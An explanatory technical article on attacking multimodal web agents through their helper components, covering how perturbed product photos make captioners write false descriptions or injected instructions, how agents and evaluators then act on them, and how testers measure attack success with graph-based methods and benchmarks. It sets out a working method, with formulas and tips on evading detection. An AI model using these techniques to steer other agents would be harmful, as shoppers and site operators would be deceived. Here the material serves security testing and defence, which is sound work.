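# Attacks on captioners, OCR and self-evaluation components in multimodal AI agents

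## What the components of a multimodal agent do

A multimodal AI agent is a program in which a language model operates websites, documents or applications for a person, using images as well as text. The agent works in a loop, looking at a page, choosing an action such as clicking or typing, carrying it out and looking again. The model that reads the page and chooses the next action is the core model, which many papers call the policy model. Designers often add helper components, which are other models or tools whose output the core model or the program running the loop relies on. A captioner turns an image into a short text description. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns text shown in an image into machine-readable text. An evaluator judges whether the agent has done what the user asked. Security researchers study these helpers because an attacker who corrupts one can sometimes steer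 the agent without tampering with the core model.

### One purchase, from page to verdict

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 910 tasks in self-hosted versions of a shop, a classifieds site and a forum. In one task, the agent must buy the cheapest red blanket in the shop's blanket category. Every task requires the agent to understand something in an image, so an agent that reads only the page's text is at a disadvantage.

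The program around the core model first builds an observation of the page, which may include a screenshot. The observation also includes the accessibility tree, a simplified text version of the page for screen readers and similar software. The tree gives each link and button an ID. A photograph adds little to this tree, so the program runs a captioner on every image and inserts the caption as the image's alt text, the field where a web author would normally describe the picture. Koh and colleagues used BLIP-2, a small public captioning model. The core model then has a name, a price and a short description of the photo for each blanket.

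The core model reads the user's request and the observation, then writes some brief reasoning and an action, such as a click on element 21. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into four stages, two of which come after the model has answered. In the first of these, the program extracts the command from the model's text and discards the explanation. In the second, it finds the page element with that number and makes the browser click it. The page changes and the loop repeats, through the product page, the cart and the checkout, until the core model issues a stop command.

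To check whether the agent bought the right item, the benchmark uses a hand-written program that finds the latest order and tests it for the correct product code and the word "Red". *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers six platforms, also scores the final state, with programs that parse documents and inspect application databases. Papers call such programs evaluators too, but the evaluators at issue in attacks on agents are models, used in the ordinary situation where nobody has written a check for the request. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built several in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*. In most of their experiments, the evaluator receives the request, the list of actions and the last screenshot, and returns success or failure. After a failure, the agent can try again with written feedback on what went wrong, a process known as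 reflection.

A program that checks an agent's work can itself use a model. Some of VisualWebArena's own checks use BLIP-2 to answer a question about a product photo, such as whether a shirt is green, because a request for a cheap green hoodie has too many valid answers to list.

### Why designers add helpers

Designers added captioners to these agents because many language models could not process images. In tests by Koh and colleagues on VisualWebArena, GPT-4 completed 7.25% of tasks from the accessibility tree alone and 12.75% with captions added. GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, reached 15.05% with the screenshot, the tree and the captions together. The designers kept the captions even though GPT-4V could process the screenshot directly. These models are old, so the figures explain why designers adopted captioners better than they describe how agents perform today.

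Computing requirements also influenced the choice of captioner. Koh and colleagues compared BLIP-2 with a larger model, LLaVA, and found little difference in task success. They kept BLIP-2 because it scored slightly higher, was smaller and needed less graphics memory, and did not give resistance to attack as a reason.

Pan and colleagues built an evaluator from separate parts for similar reasons. A captioner describes the screenshot, and a text-only model uses that description, the agent's actions and the request to reach a verdict. On WebArena, the mostly text-based benchmark from which VisualWebArena grew, the evaluator with GPT-4 as its text-only model agreed with the benchmark's own checks on 82.1% of tasks, compared with 80.6% for GPT-4V judging screenshots directly. A version built entirely from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, agreed on 74.4%. A developer could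 run that version cheaply on local machines and read the captions to see why it had reached a verdict. However, the text-only model has no access to details the caption omits. To reduce invented details in the captions, Pan and colleagues also gave the captioner the output of an OCR tool. An evaluator can therefore contain a captioner that depends on OCR, and both are easy to miss when listing an agent's components.

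OCR reads fine text that captioning models generally miss. About 17% of VisualWebArena tasks require reading text inside an image. Related tools parse the whole screen. *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (2024) introduced a system that finds the icons in a screenshot and describes what each one does. With the resulting list, GPT-4V did much better on a test of locating screen elements. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) notes that specialised tools reduce the perceptual burden on the agent but add considerable computation. OCR and visual recognition are sometimes necessary, because a remote desktop or drawing canvas may expose no text to the program. *Tactile* (2026) keeps them as fallbacks for such cases in a system that otherwise prefers accessibility data.

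Evaluators and search are meant to get more successes from the same core model by using more computation on each task. Pan and colleagues used their evaluator to decide when a GPT-4 agent on WebArena should reflect and retry, which raised its success rate by up to 29% in relative terms, from a base of roughly one task in six. In search, the agent explores several possible actions and chooses between them using a value function, a model that scores how promising each option looks. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) used search to raise a GPT-4o agent's success rate on VisualWebArena from 18.9% to 26.4%.

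A later variant compares whole attempts. In the best configuration reported in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each make five attempts at a task. Opus records facts about what happened in them, and GPT-5 picks the best attempt, so one model's decision again depends on another model's text. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes the same method, explains that the raw record of an attempt is too dense to compare directly, so the judge works from short narratives of the agent's actions and their effects.

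Evaluators also differ in what they read. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares its own verifier with two earlier evaluators. WebVoyager's evaluator reads screenshots and the agent's final answer but not its action history. WebJudge reads selected screenshots and the full action history but ignores the final answer, because an agent may report a success that never happened. Rosset and colleagues' verifier reads screenshots, the action history and the final answer, and makes a separate pass for side effects, such as an item in the cart that nobody requested. They made these choices for accuracy, but the choices also determine how much of an attacker's material the evaluator reads.

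### Agents without a captioner

Many current agents skip the captioner and give the core model the screenshot itself. *GUICrafter* (Fan et al., 2026) attributes the shift to page code and accessibility trees, which proved inconsistent, volatile and hard to scale. Shen and colleagues used only screenshots for all nine models in their main experiments, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Screenshots are available on every platform, while accessibility data may be incomplete or missing.

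Commercial tools follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation describes a loop in which Claude requests a screenshot and replies with actions, such as a left click at given pixel coordinates. The developer's application performs the click and sends back a new screenshot. No other model describes the screenshot to Claude first. OpenAI lets developers choose between a toolset that works from screenshots and one that reads page text, and charges for screenshots as image input.

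Many agents in use in late 2026 have no captioner, so attacks on captioners are irrelevant to them. Anyone assessing an agent should first find out whether it has one, and should check the evaluator as well as the main loop, since a captioner can be in either. Captioners still make sense where the core model accepts only text, or where a developer wants cheap local processing. Other helper components are still in use. Han and colleagues note that agents commonly pair the screenshot with a list of clickable elements, and that the description of each element may come from the page's code, from nearby text or from OCR.

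### The vocabulary of attack

The attacker in most of this research is an ordinary user of the site. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a seller who controls the photo and description of their own product but cannot alter the buyer's request, the agent, the site's design or anyone else's listing.

Suppose this seller may change only the photo. A perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, chosen to alter a model's output: for example, faint noise over a picture of a blue blanket that leads a captioner to describe it as red. Researchers usually cap the size of the change, most often with the L-infinity norm. If δᵢ is the change to the i-th colour value in the image, the rule is

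max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

so that no single value moves by more than ε. Wu and colleagues set ε at 16/256. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value on a scale of 256 steps, and a value of 120 may then end up anywhere from 104 to 136. The rule limits how far each value moves and places no limit on how many values move. As Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, note, an L-infinity limit tends to produce small changes to many elements, so the noise can cover the whole photo. Wu and colleagues treat 16/256 as a common standard for a change people will not notice. It is a convention, and a plain, smooth picture may show the noise more readily than a busy one.

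Jain and colleagues call an attack untargeted if any wrong output will do, and targeted if it aims at an output the attacker picked in advance. Someone selling a blanket needs a targeted attack, because a caption that mistakes the blanket for a dog would not help sell it.

How an attacker finds the perturbation depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate which pixel changes make a chosen caption more likely. Anyone who downloads BLIP-2 has this access. With black-box access, as with GPT-4o through its paid interface, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. An attacker can have white-box access to one part of an agent and black-box access to another. Wu and colleagues point out that tools for preparing input often run on the user's side and are likely to be open-weight models, even when the core model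 runs on a company's servers.

An attacker with only black-box access can still send many queries and learn from the answers. They can also use a transfer attack, optimising the perturbation on models they have and then using it on one they cannot inspect. Wu and colleagues, for instance, optimise images against several versions of CLIP, a public model that matches pictures to text, and show the results to GPT-4o. The method depends on different models making similar mistakes, which is not guaranteed.

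Prompt injection is text in the agent's environment that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction, such as a line in a product description directing shopping assistants to choose that product. Anthropic warns developers that instructions on webpages or inside images might override the user's own. A perturbed photo can also inject a prompt if it makes the captioner write out a command, even though a person looking at the page would see no words. If the perturbation only makes the captioner report the wrong colour, it isn't prompt injection, because the caption contains no instruction.

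Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker's goal is achieved. If a seller's photo appears in 50 shopping tasks and the agent buys the seller's blanket in 10 of them, the ASR is 20%. The figure depends on where the researcher measures it, because a perturbation may produce the false caption nearly every time but seldom change the purchase. Han and colleagues count only the action that the browser executes. The user's success rate can't be calculated by subtracting the ASR from 100%, because an agent under attack may buy nothing, which meets neither the attacker's goal nor the user's.

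### How a seller's pixels become the agent's text

In the red blanket example, suppose the seller's blue blanket is the cheapest in the category. The seller uploads a perturbed photo of it, and the captioner describes a red blanket. That description enters the accessibility tree as alt text, in the same form as every other caption on the page. The core model compares the prices of the blankets described as red, finds that this one is the cheapest and clicks on it. The model reasons correctly from a false caption, and nothing in its text input shows that an attacker shaped that caption.

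The helper also lets a seller who can edit only pixels place words in the core model's input, possibly including words that read as instructions. A moderator who checks the listing's text will find nothing wrong, and the photo looks normal. Wu and colleagues consider image changes a more realistic threat than text changes because they are hard to detect and easy to deny.

The deception could fail at the core model or the evaluator. A core model that also receives the screenshot can compare the caption with the image of a blue blanket, and may or may not give the image more weight. An evaluator might reject the completed order. But an evaluator that relies on the same captioner gets the same false description, and will conclude that the order matches the request for a cheap red blanket. Wu and colleagues trace such paths by treating the agent as a graph and weighting each connection by the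 attack success it could carry.

The captioner may be an easier target than the core model. It is often small and public, and it processes the seller's photo as a separate image, whereas the core model may be secret and may see the photo only as a small patch of a crowded screenshot. However, an attack on the captioner succeeds only if the core model then acts on the corrupted caption.

Adding an evaluator can make the agent safer or less safe. The evaluator can catch a bad purchase before the agent reports success. It can also approve a bad purchase, or reject a legitimate attempt and send the core model back to the page with feedback that the attacker has influenced.

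## Mapping the components and setting up the test

Whether an evaluator catches or approves a bad purchase depends on its inputs and on how often a corrupted caption or action reaches it. Testers can record both with Agent Robustness Evaluation, a method Wu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Testers draw the agent's components as a graph, mark the inputs an attacker can change, and measure how much of the attack remains at each connection.

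### Drawing the graph

The graph consists of nodes joined by arrows, called edges. Wu and colleagues use one node for everything the agent observes in its environment and another for the end of the run. Every other node is a component, and an edge from one component to another means that the first component's output is an input to the second. In the simplest agent, one edge runs from the environment to the core model and another from the core model to the end of the run. A captioner adds a second route from the environment to the core model.

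In an agent that uses reflection, one edge runs from the evaluator to the finish, for attempts the evaluator accepts. Another carries the evaluator's feedback to a second copy of the core model, which makes the next attempt. In a search agent, the value function sits between the actions the core model proposes and the action the program carries out.

The tester then divides the environment into trusted and untrusted parts. On a shopping site, only the attacking seller's own listing is untrusted. An attack can enter through any edge that carries untrusted content directly from the page to a component. In the agent that shops for a red blanket, the seller's photo enters through the captioner, through the screenshot that the core model reads, and perhaps through the evaluator.

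Some components are easy to leave off the drawing. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 68 popular open-source web-agent projects. In 85% of them, a language model first rewrites the user's request as a structured goal. In 16%, a language model turns the planned action into a browser operation, while the rest use fixed rules for this step. A model that rewrites the request before the agent has opened a page reads only trusted text, so a seller's photo cannot reach it. A model that picks the element to click generally has to read something from the page, so the drawing should include an edge from the page to that model.

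### Adversarial influence and edge weights

Each edge carries some output, such as a caption, which Wu and colleagues call c. They define its adversarial influence, AdvIn(c), as the tightest upper bound on the expected ASR if the edge carries c and the attacker corrupts nothing further along. To apply the definition, imagine that the components after the edge do exactly what c suggests. If the attacker's goal would follow, AdvIn(c) is 1. Otherwise it is 0. Values in between are possible only if the environment itself behaves unpredictably, and Wu and colleagues assume that it does not. They give a rule for each kind of output:

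| What passes along the edge | AdvIn(c) is 1 if |
|---|---|
| Observation | it comes from the untrusted part of the environment |
| Caption | a core model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal |
| Reflection | a core model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal |
| Action | it leads to the attacker's goal |
| Nothing, because the step never ran | never: the value is always 0 |

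Applying the scoring rule to captions takes some judgement. If a user asks for the cheapest red blanket, a caption that describes a blue blanket as red scores 1 when that blanket is the cheapest in the category, because a core model that follows the request would buy it. The caption scores 0 when the blanket is expensive, because the model would buy a different one.

The edge weight λ(e) is the average adversarial influence of the values that pass along the edge e during the attack:

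λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)], with c drawn from pₑ

Here pₑ is the distribution of values on the edge after the earlier components have run, including any the attacker has corrupted. When every AdvIn is 0 or 1, the weight is a fraction of runs.

In Wu and colleagues' example, the attacker hijacks 80% of the captions, and the core model follows a hijacked caption half the time. The edge from the captioner to the core model has a weight of 0.8, because a core model that always followed its captions would achieve the attacker's goal in 80% of runs. The edge leaving the core model carries actions and has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, because only 40% of those actions could lead to the attacker's goal, whatever comes after them. The untrusted photo starts with a weight of 1, so the captioner removes a fifth of the attack's influence and the core model removes half of what is left. With a real captioner and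 GPT-4o, the weights were 0.92 and 0.31.

The 0.8 shows what could happen if the developer changed a later component, but it doesn't predict this agent's ASR, which is at most 40%. A new core model that relied more on captions could double the ASR with the same captioner and attack. The weight also depends only on the components before the edge, so a tester can measure it once and reuse it. Wu and colleagues did this with captions that GPT-4o generated for its own use, and later used the measured weight as an upper bound for a defence that relies on such captions.

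The ceiling assumes that the attacker corrupts nothing further along, so it covers only harm that travels through that one edge. If the seller's photo also reaches the evaluator, the attack has another route, and the final ASR can exceed 40%. The edge weight also depends on the particular attack used to measure it. Wu and colleagues describe their attacks as giving only a lower bound on the risk, and a better perturbation might hijack 95% of the captions. The ceiling therefore applies only to the known attack, and a more skilled attacker could exceed it by doing more damage to earlier components.

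### Adding a component

Agents with reflection skip some steps in some runs. If the evaluator accepts the first attempt in 40% of runs, the agent makes no second attempt in those runs, and they count as 0 on every edge leading to it. None of those edges can therefore weigh more than 0.6.

Suppose the agent that shops for a blanket runs 100 times. The core model's first attempt picks the seller's blanket in 40 runs, so the edge from the core model to the evaluator has a weight of 0.40. The evaluator accepts 22 of these choices. It sends 50 runs back for a second attempt, and eight of those end with the seller's blanket. The two edges that lead to a successful attack therefore have weights of 0.22 and 0.08, and the ASR is their sum, 30%. Dividing the eight by the 50 second attempts would give 16%, which is the success rate of the second attempt alone and can't be added to the 22%.

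In this example, the evaluator cuts the ASR from 40% to 30%, as one would hope if the attacker's material never reached it. If the seller's photo reaches the evaluator, the graph gains an edge of weight 1 from the untrusted part of the page. The evaluator might then accept 30 of the 40 bad choices and reject some honest attempts with feedback that favours the seller's blanket. If 15 of the second attempts ended with that blanket, the ASR would be 45%, worse than the 40% without an evaluator. Wu and colleagues found both effects in real agents, though the changes were smaller.

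They say only that a component with trusted inputs will typically lower the weight. That qualification matters for evaluators because even one that the attacker cannot reach will sometimes reject a correct attempt, and the core model then returns to a page that still contains the perturbed photo.

To test each case, Wu and colleagues gave a component either a clean caption or one from an attacked captioner. This let them corrupt the evaluator alone, the core model alone or both, and compare the results on the same tasks. A tester can make a similar substitution at the end of the graph. *ceLLMate* (2025) introduced a sandbox that restricts what a browser agent may do. To test it, the researchers replaced the agent with scripts that directly carried out an attacker's goals, taken from *WASP*, a prompt-injection benchmark that Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) built on copies of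 GitLab and Reddit. Such a script sets the weight of the graph's action edge to 1, so the sandbox failed to stop any harm that still occurs. Testing a safeguard that sits after the core model this way takes little effort, because nobody has to find a working attack first.

### How Wu and colleagues built VWA-Adv

Wu and colleagues measured their edge weights on VWA-Adv, a benchmark of 200 adversarial tasks adapted from VisualWebArena. They wrote the attacker's goals and the checks by hand, in four steps.

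They first sampled a task and ran the best agent from the original VisualWebArena paper on it. If the agent failed, they chose another task. Koh and colleagues had found a considerable gap between agents and people on this benchmark, so without the filter many results would have shown only that the agent could not do the task.

Next, they picked a trigger, the one image or piece of text that the attacker controls, at random from what the agent had encountered during the task. With text access, the attacker adds one piece of text to their own listing. With image access, the attacker perturbs one image within the 16/256 limit, and that image fills less than 5% of the pixels on the page.

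Wu and colleagues then gave the attacker a goal other than success at the user's task and wrote a script to check whether the attack achieved it. Some goals involve what they call illusioning, which means deceiving the agent about a fact, such as an item's colour (as with the blue blanket that passes for red), price, number of reviews or place in the list. Others involve goal misdirection, which means getting the agent to do something else, such as putting the item in the cart, upvoting a post, or offering a seller a higher price when the user asked for a lower one. An attacker with only a photo can attempt either kind through the captioner.

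Finally, they start the agent on the page with the trigger. When the agent stops, the script checks the final state of the site and, where relevant, the agent's answer. It may test whether the target product is in the cart, whether the agent has reached a certain address, or whether a form contains the attacker's text. For the form, GPT-4 judges whether the wording is close enough.

### What task selection and the starting page do to the rate

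Wu and colleagues selected solvable tasks based on GPT-4V's performance, which they note gave their agents a higher success rate without attacks than Koh and colleagues' agents had. They also chose the wording of their text injections for its effect on GPT-4V. Some of the other core models' apparent resistance to text injection may therefore come from being tested on tasks and wording selected for GPT-4V.

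The filter's effect on the ASR is harder to predict. Difficult tasks could lower the rate, because an agent may never get as far as the attacker's goal, or raise it, because the agent may be less sure of the right answer and easier to mislead. The results in VWA-Adv apply to tasks that a 2024 agent could finish, and newer agents can finish many that the filter removed. Wu and colleagues asked for new adversarial tasks as agents improve.

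The starting page has a clearer effect. Agents take different routes through a site, and an agent that never opens the seller's listing cannot fall for the photo. By starting every run at the trigger, Wu and colleagues measured the ASR given exposure. To estimate the share of all shopping sessions that end in the attacker's favour, one has to multiply by the chance of exposure:

share of sessions ≈ chance of reaching the trigger × ASR once there

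If one session in ten reaches the seller's page and the ASR there is 30%, the attacker succeeds in about 3% of sessions. This estimate is rough because an agent that has already compared several blankets may behave differently from one that starts at the listing. A seller can raise the chance of exposure with a low price or an advertisement. The ASR given exposure is better for comparing agent designs, because the overall success rate also depends on browsing habits.

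An agent can start on the right page and still not read the trigger. In one *WASP* task, the user asks the agent to comment on a GitLab issue whose description contains the prompt injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can post the comment without reading the description. Its replacement task requires one comment if the issue mentions critical data loss and another if it doesn't, so the agent has to read the attacker's text. Similarly, a tester who perturbs a product photo can ask for something only the photo shows.

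*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) narrows the test further, to a single call to a language model. Its "threat snapshots" hold fixed everything the model has received up to that call, insert the attack and score the reply. The paper compares 34 models this way and represents a longer attack as a chain of snapshots. Because the method examines one model at a time and treats the output of any others as part of the surrounding program, a snapshot of the core model would take the false caption as given. It could show how often the caption misleads the core model, but the tester would have to measure separately how often the captioner produces it.

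### Choosing the attacker's access

An attacker's access can differ between components, so the tester should record it for each one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box access into two levels. The attacker sees either the scores the model gives to possible outputs, which is the stronger form of access, or only the finished text.

Evtimov and colleagues object that many attacks on web agents assume too powerful an adversary. They criticise Wu and colleagues for assuming full knowledge of the agent, since most commercial agents are closed. The objection is strong against an attack on a company's own core model, but weaker against the captioner attack, which needs only the parameters of a public captioner, and the transfer attacks, which need no access to the agent's own models. Developers testing their own agent can reasonably assume that an attacker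 has white-box access to any component with published parameters. They can add a black-box test to measure how well an attacker would do without knowing which captioner the agent uses.

Access to the page matters as much as access to the models. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight core models with five kinds of attack. One adds text to the user's instruction, and the other four place content on the page. GPT-6.1 Sol clicked on the attacker's buttons and links in only 4.1% of the page-based runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 1.9%, but the attack on the user's instruction succeeded against them about a third of the time. A seller cannot change the user's instruction, so an average over all five attacks would overstate the danger from sellers and understate the danger from anyone who can.

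### Letting the attacker adapt

Testing a new component against a fixed set of attacks shows only whether it stops those attacks. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden output. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported an ASR near zero, but attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that rely on careful prompting let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's ready-made attacks, but more than 95% once a search procedure could refine the attack. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker generous computing power because they were testing whether a defence worked at all, not how hard it was to break.

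*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attack may need little adapting to get past a defence. The attacker controls a pop-up and the page behind it, knows how the defence works but not its parameters, and gets at most ten tries per page. Against an agent protected by SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots, the rate of completed attacks rose from 15.9% to 80.6%. The study excluded pixel perturbations, so these figures reflect only changes to the pop-up's wording and appearance. The same reasoning applies to a perturbed photo that a tester optimised before the developer added an evaluator.

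Each time the developer adds a component, the tester should therefore search for an attack again with that component in place. Wu and colleagues did part of this. They adapted their attack to the evaluator by letting the attacked captioner's output reach both the evaluator and the core model. An attacker who chose captions specifically to persuade the evaluator might do better.

A fair test limits the attacker's search and measures success separately from it. Huang and colleagues compared an attacker that learned from earlier results with one that chose attacks at random, giving each 100 runs per website for each core model. The learning attacker's ASR was 20.4%, and the random attacker's was 15.2%. With unequal budgets, the difference might have come from extra tries. Zhang and colleagues used the ten tries only to find a promising page, then measured the success rate in three new runs.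 If they had counted the successful try itself, a lucky result would have raised the rate. Han and colleagues similarly stopped changing their perturbed images before testing them on user requests they had kept out of the optimisation.

### Clean baselines

The tester has to run the same tasks without the attack, partly to check whether the attacker's goal is met anyway. An agent asked for a cheap blanket may buy the attacking seller's blanket even from an unaltered page. Han and colleagues kept only tasks in which the clean run succeeded and the agent chose an item other than the attacker's, so every successful attack in their test changed the agent's choice. Huang and colleagues require that the attacker's goal not already be met when each run begins. *Harness Matters* reports that some agents took unsafe actions even on pages with no injected instruction or deceptive content. Without a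 clean run, a tester would attribute those actions to the attack.

A failed attack is also ambiguous, because the agent may have resisted it or may have been unable to operate the page. Wu, Chen and colleagues pair each attack with a harmless task that requires the same interaction, and count a failed attack as a defence only if the agent can complete the harmless task. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed, and the agent can complete the harmless task for all 20 successes but only 50 of the 80 failures. The other 30 failures provide no evidence about security, and excluding them raises the attack success rate from 20% to 29% (20 of 70). VWA-Adv's filter solves only part of this problem, because it shows that one agent could complete the user's task but not whether each agent could carry out the attacker's.

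An attack can harm the user even when it fails to achieve the attacker's goal. Huang and colleagues' agents completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks with no attack and 44.4% under the adaptive attack. The tester should therefore report the user's success rate next to the ASR. Tests on clean pages also show how often a defence raises false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tested DeAction, a guard that compares each proposed action with the user's task, on pages containing nothing more harmful than a cookie banner. It raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs for an agent that reads both the screenshot and a list of page elements, and in five of 60 for one that reads only the screenshot.

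### Attempted and completed harm

Agents often start on the attacker's goal without finishing it. In tests by Evtimov and colleagues, agents began to follow the injected instruction in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the agent, but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. Many of those goals take several unfamiliar steps, such as creating an access token and sending it to an outside address. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) warns that an agent may appear to resist an injection only because following it is too much work. The paper therefore adds a goal that takes a single click, to distinguish agents that are unwilling to follow the injection from those that give up.

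The gap is much smaller when the attacker only needs the agent to pick the wrong item. In Han and colleagues' tests with SeeAct, an agent that works on live websites, the perturbed image made the agent choose the targeted item in 90.0% of cases, and the agent completed the resulting purchase or booking in 86.9%. The user had already asked for a purchase, so the attack didn't need to change the task. A high rate of wrong choices is therefore a good guide to the number of wrong orders for the seller with the blue blanket, but not to the success of an attacker who wants the agent to leave the shop and do something unrelated.

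Zhang and colleagues record three levels of harm: the agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it, or completes the harmful action. A single figure can mislead. For example, under the fixed attack, the screenshot-only agent with SnapGuard reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of the runs that had one, but never interacted with it. The attacker still succeeded in 24.3% of all runs because some pop-ups started a harmful download with one click, without a second page.

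Which level counts as success depends on the test's purpose. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) deliberately errs on the side of caution by counting any diversion from the user's task. That suits a developer deciding whether a defence is strict enough, but it would overstate the number of stolen tokens. Completed harm can also be temporary. VWA-Adv scores the final state, so an attack fails if the agent puts the seller's blanket in the cart and then removes it. Huang and colleagues add a separate check for harm that occurred and was later undone. This check is especially useful for agents with an evaluator, whose purpose may be to undo bad actions. Undoing the action is less reassuring for a private message, which the recipient may read before anyone deletes it.

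Small differences in ASR between agents may be due to chance. If a tester runs all 200 tasks in VWA-Adv and finds an ASR of 30%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 36%. Wu and colleagues measured changes of five to seven percentage points when they added an evaluator or a value function. Running both agents on the same tasks, as they did, makes the comparison more precise, especially if the tester counts the tasks whose outcome changed. Repeating the whole test also helps. Huang and colleagues ran their adaptive attack three times on one core model, Qwen3-VL, and got ASRs of 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%. The random attacker got 11.6% against the same model, so for Qwen3-VL the advantage of adapting is no larger than the variation between runs, although the average ASR over all eight models was higher with the adaptive attack.

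## Testing the captioner

A captioner test should measure how often an attacked photo leads to the caption the attacker wants, and how often the agent then does what the attacker wants. The first rate depends only on the captioner, so a tester can measure it without running the agent, while the second depends mostly on the core model.

### Making the captioner write a chosen text

A captioner writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Anyone who has its parameters can calculate how likely it is to write a particular text for a particular photo. In the white-box attack, the attacker picks a text and searches for the perturbation that makes the text most likely:

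maximise log p(z | x + δ), subject to max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here x is the seller's original photo, δ is the perturbation, δᵢ is the change to the i-th colour value, and ε is the limit of 16/256. The attacker's text is z, and p(z | x + δ) is the probability that the captioner writes exactly z for the altered photo. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which perturbation is best, but it turns a product of token probabilities into a sum that is easier to work with:

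log p(z | x + δ) = Σₜ log p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, x + δ)

where zₜ is the t-th token of the text. Longer texts are harder because every token has to be likely. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of only 35%. The attacker can often succeed well short of certainty, though, since a captioner that always writes its most likely next token will produce z once every token of z ranks first.

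The search method is projected gradient descent. The attacker calculates, for each colour value in the photo, whether raising or lowering it would make z more likely, and moves all the values slightly in the better direction. Any value that has gone past the limit returns to it, which is the "projection". The attacker repeats these steps until the captioner writes z or stops getting closer. (The word "descent" comes from an equivalent version of the problem, which minimises −log p.)

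The formula doesn't include the core model, the user's request or the rest of the page. The core model matters only when the attacker chooses z. A seller can therefore do all the work on their own computer and upload one finished photo, leaving no failed attempts in anyone's logs.

The captioner reproduced word for word 11 of the 12 target texts that Wu and colleagues list as examples, including some instructions several sentences long. A tester should run this part on the deployed captioner, with the photo as the site serves it. Many sites resize and compress uploads, which may destroy a perturbation that worked on the original file.

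### From a false caption to a wrong action

The edge weights of 0.92 and 0.31 for GPT-4o come from the final version of Wu and colleagues' paper, in which 92% of the captions carried the attacker's text and the attacker achieved their goal in 31% of tasks. With GPT-4V as the core model, the attacker succeeded in 67% of tasks, again by perturbing a single image.

The attack succeeded in 31% of tasks with GPT-4o, and the caption carried the attacker's text in 92% of tasks, which suggests that GPT-4o followed about a third of the hijacked captions (0.31 / 0.92). The same calculation gives 73% for GPT-4V. Both estimates assume that the attack never succeeded in the other 8% of tasks. If it had succeeded in all of them, GPT-4o would have followed only 25% of the hijacked captions, or (0.31 − 0.08) / 0.92.

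The real error is probably much smaller. In the first version of the paper, from June 2024, Wu and colleagues replaced the captioner with captions that each core model wrote for itself, and left the perturbed photo on the page. The ASR for GPT-4o fell to 5% on tasks that involved a false fact. If the attack succeeded at the same rate in the 8% of tasks without a hijacked caption, those tasks would contribute less than half a percentage point to the 31%.

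The first version also gives a higher headline figure for the attack, 75% with GPT-4V, which later papers still quote. It reports false facts ("illusioning") and changed goals ("goal misdirection") separately:

| Core model | User's tasks completed without captions, no attack | User's tasks completed with captions, no attack | ASR, false facts | ASR, changed goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 60% | 82% | 75% | 57% |
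| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 62% | 56% | 28% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46% | 61% | 58% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 74% | 48% | 11% |

The 75% figure covers only false-fact goals, while the later 67% covers both kinds of goal. If about 55% of the tasks involved false facts, the numbers in the table would average 67% for GPT-4V and 31% for GPT-4o, the same as in the final version. The two versions therefore seem to report the same results in different ways.

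The combined figure of 31% covers very different results. GPT-4o seldom followed an instruction in a caption, and Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI trains the model to rank instructions by their source. Such training can't be expected to help against a caption that describes a blue blanket as red, because that caption contains no instruction to reject, so the relevant figure for the dishonest blanket seller is 48%.

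A seller's photo also stays on the site for many shoppers with different requests, so Wu and colleagues repeated successful attacks from the same starting page with a new user request. The attack worked again in 87% of cases with GPT-4V, 82% with Claude 3 Opus, and 67% with both Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. These rates are higher than those in the table partly because they exclude every photo that failed the first time. They still show that a successful photo seldom depends on the exact wording of one request.

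### Why core models follow false captions

To save money, developers tend to use captioners that an attacker can also download. About 70% of the pages in Wu and colleagues' tests contained more than ten images, and captioning every image with a commercial model would add more than ten paid calls for each of those pages.

The attacker can also target text that doesn't look like a caption. Training makes ordinary descriptions likely, but the captioner can still assign some probability to any sequence of tokens, and the perturbation raises the probability of the sequence the attacker chose.

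The core model then receives the attacker's chosen text as ordinary alt text, in the same input as the user's request. When Wu and colleagues showed GPT-4V the perturbed images on their own, it described them accurately in 95% of cases and never produced the attacker's caption. But it usually did what the attacker wanted when its input included the false caption. They conclude that these models favour text when text and image disagree. A defender could use a consistency check to look for such disagreements.

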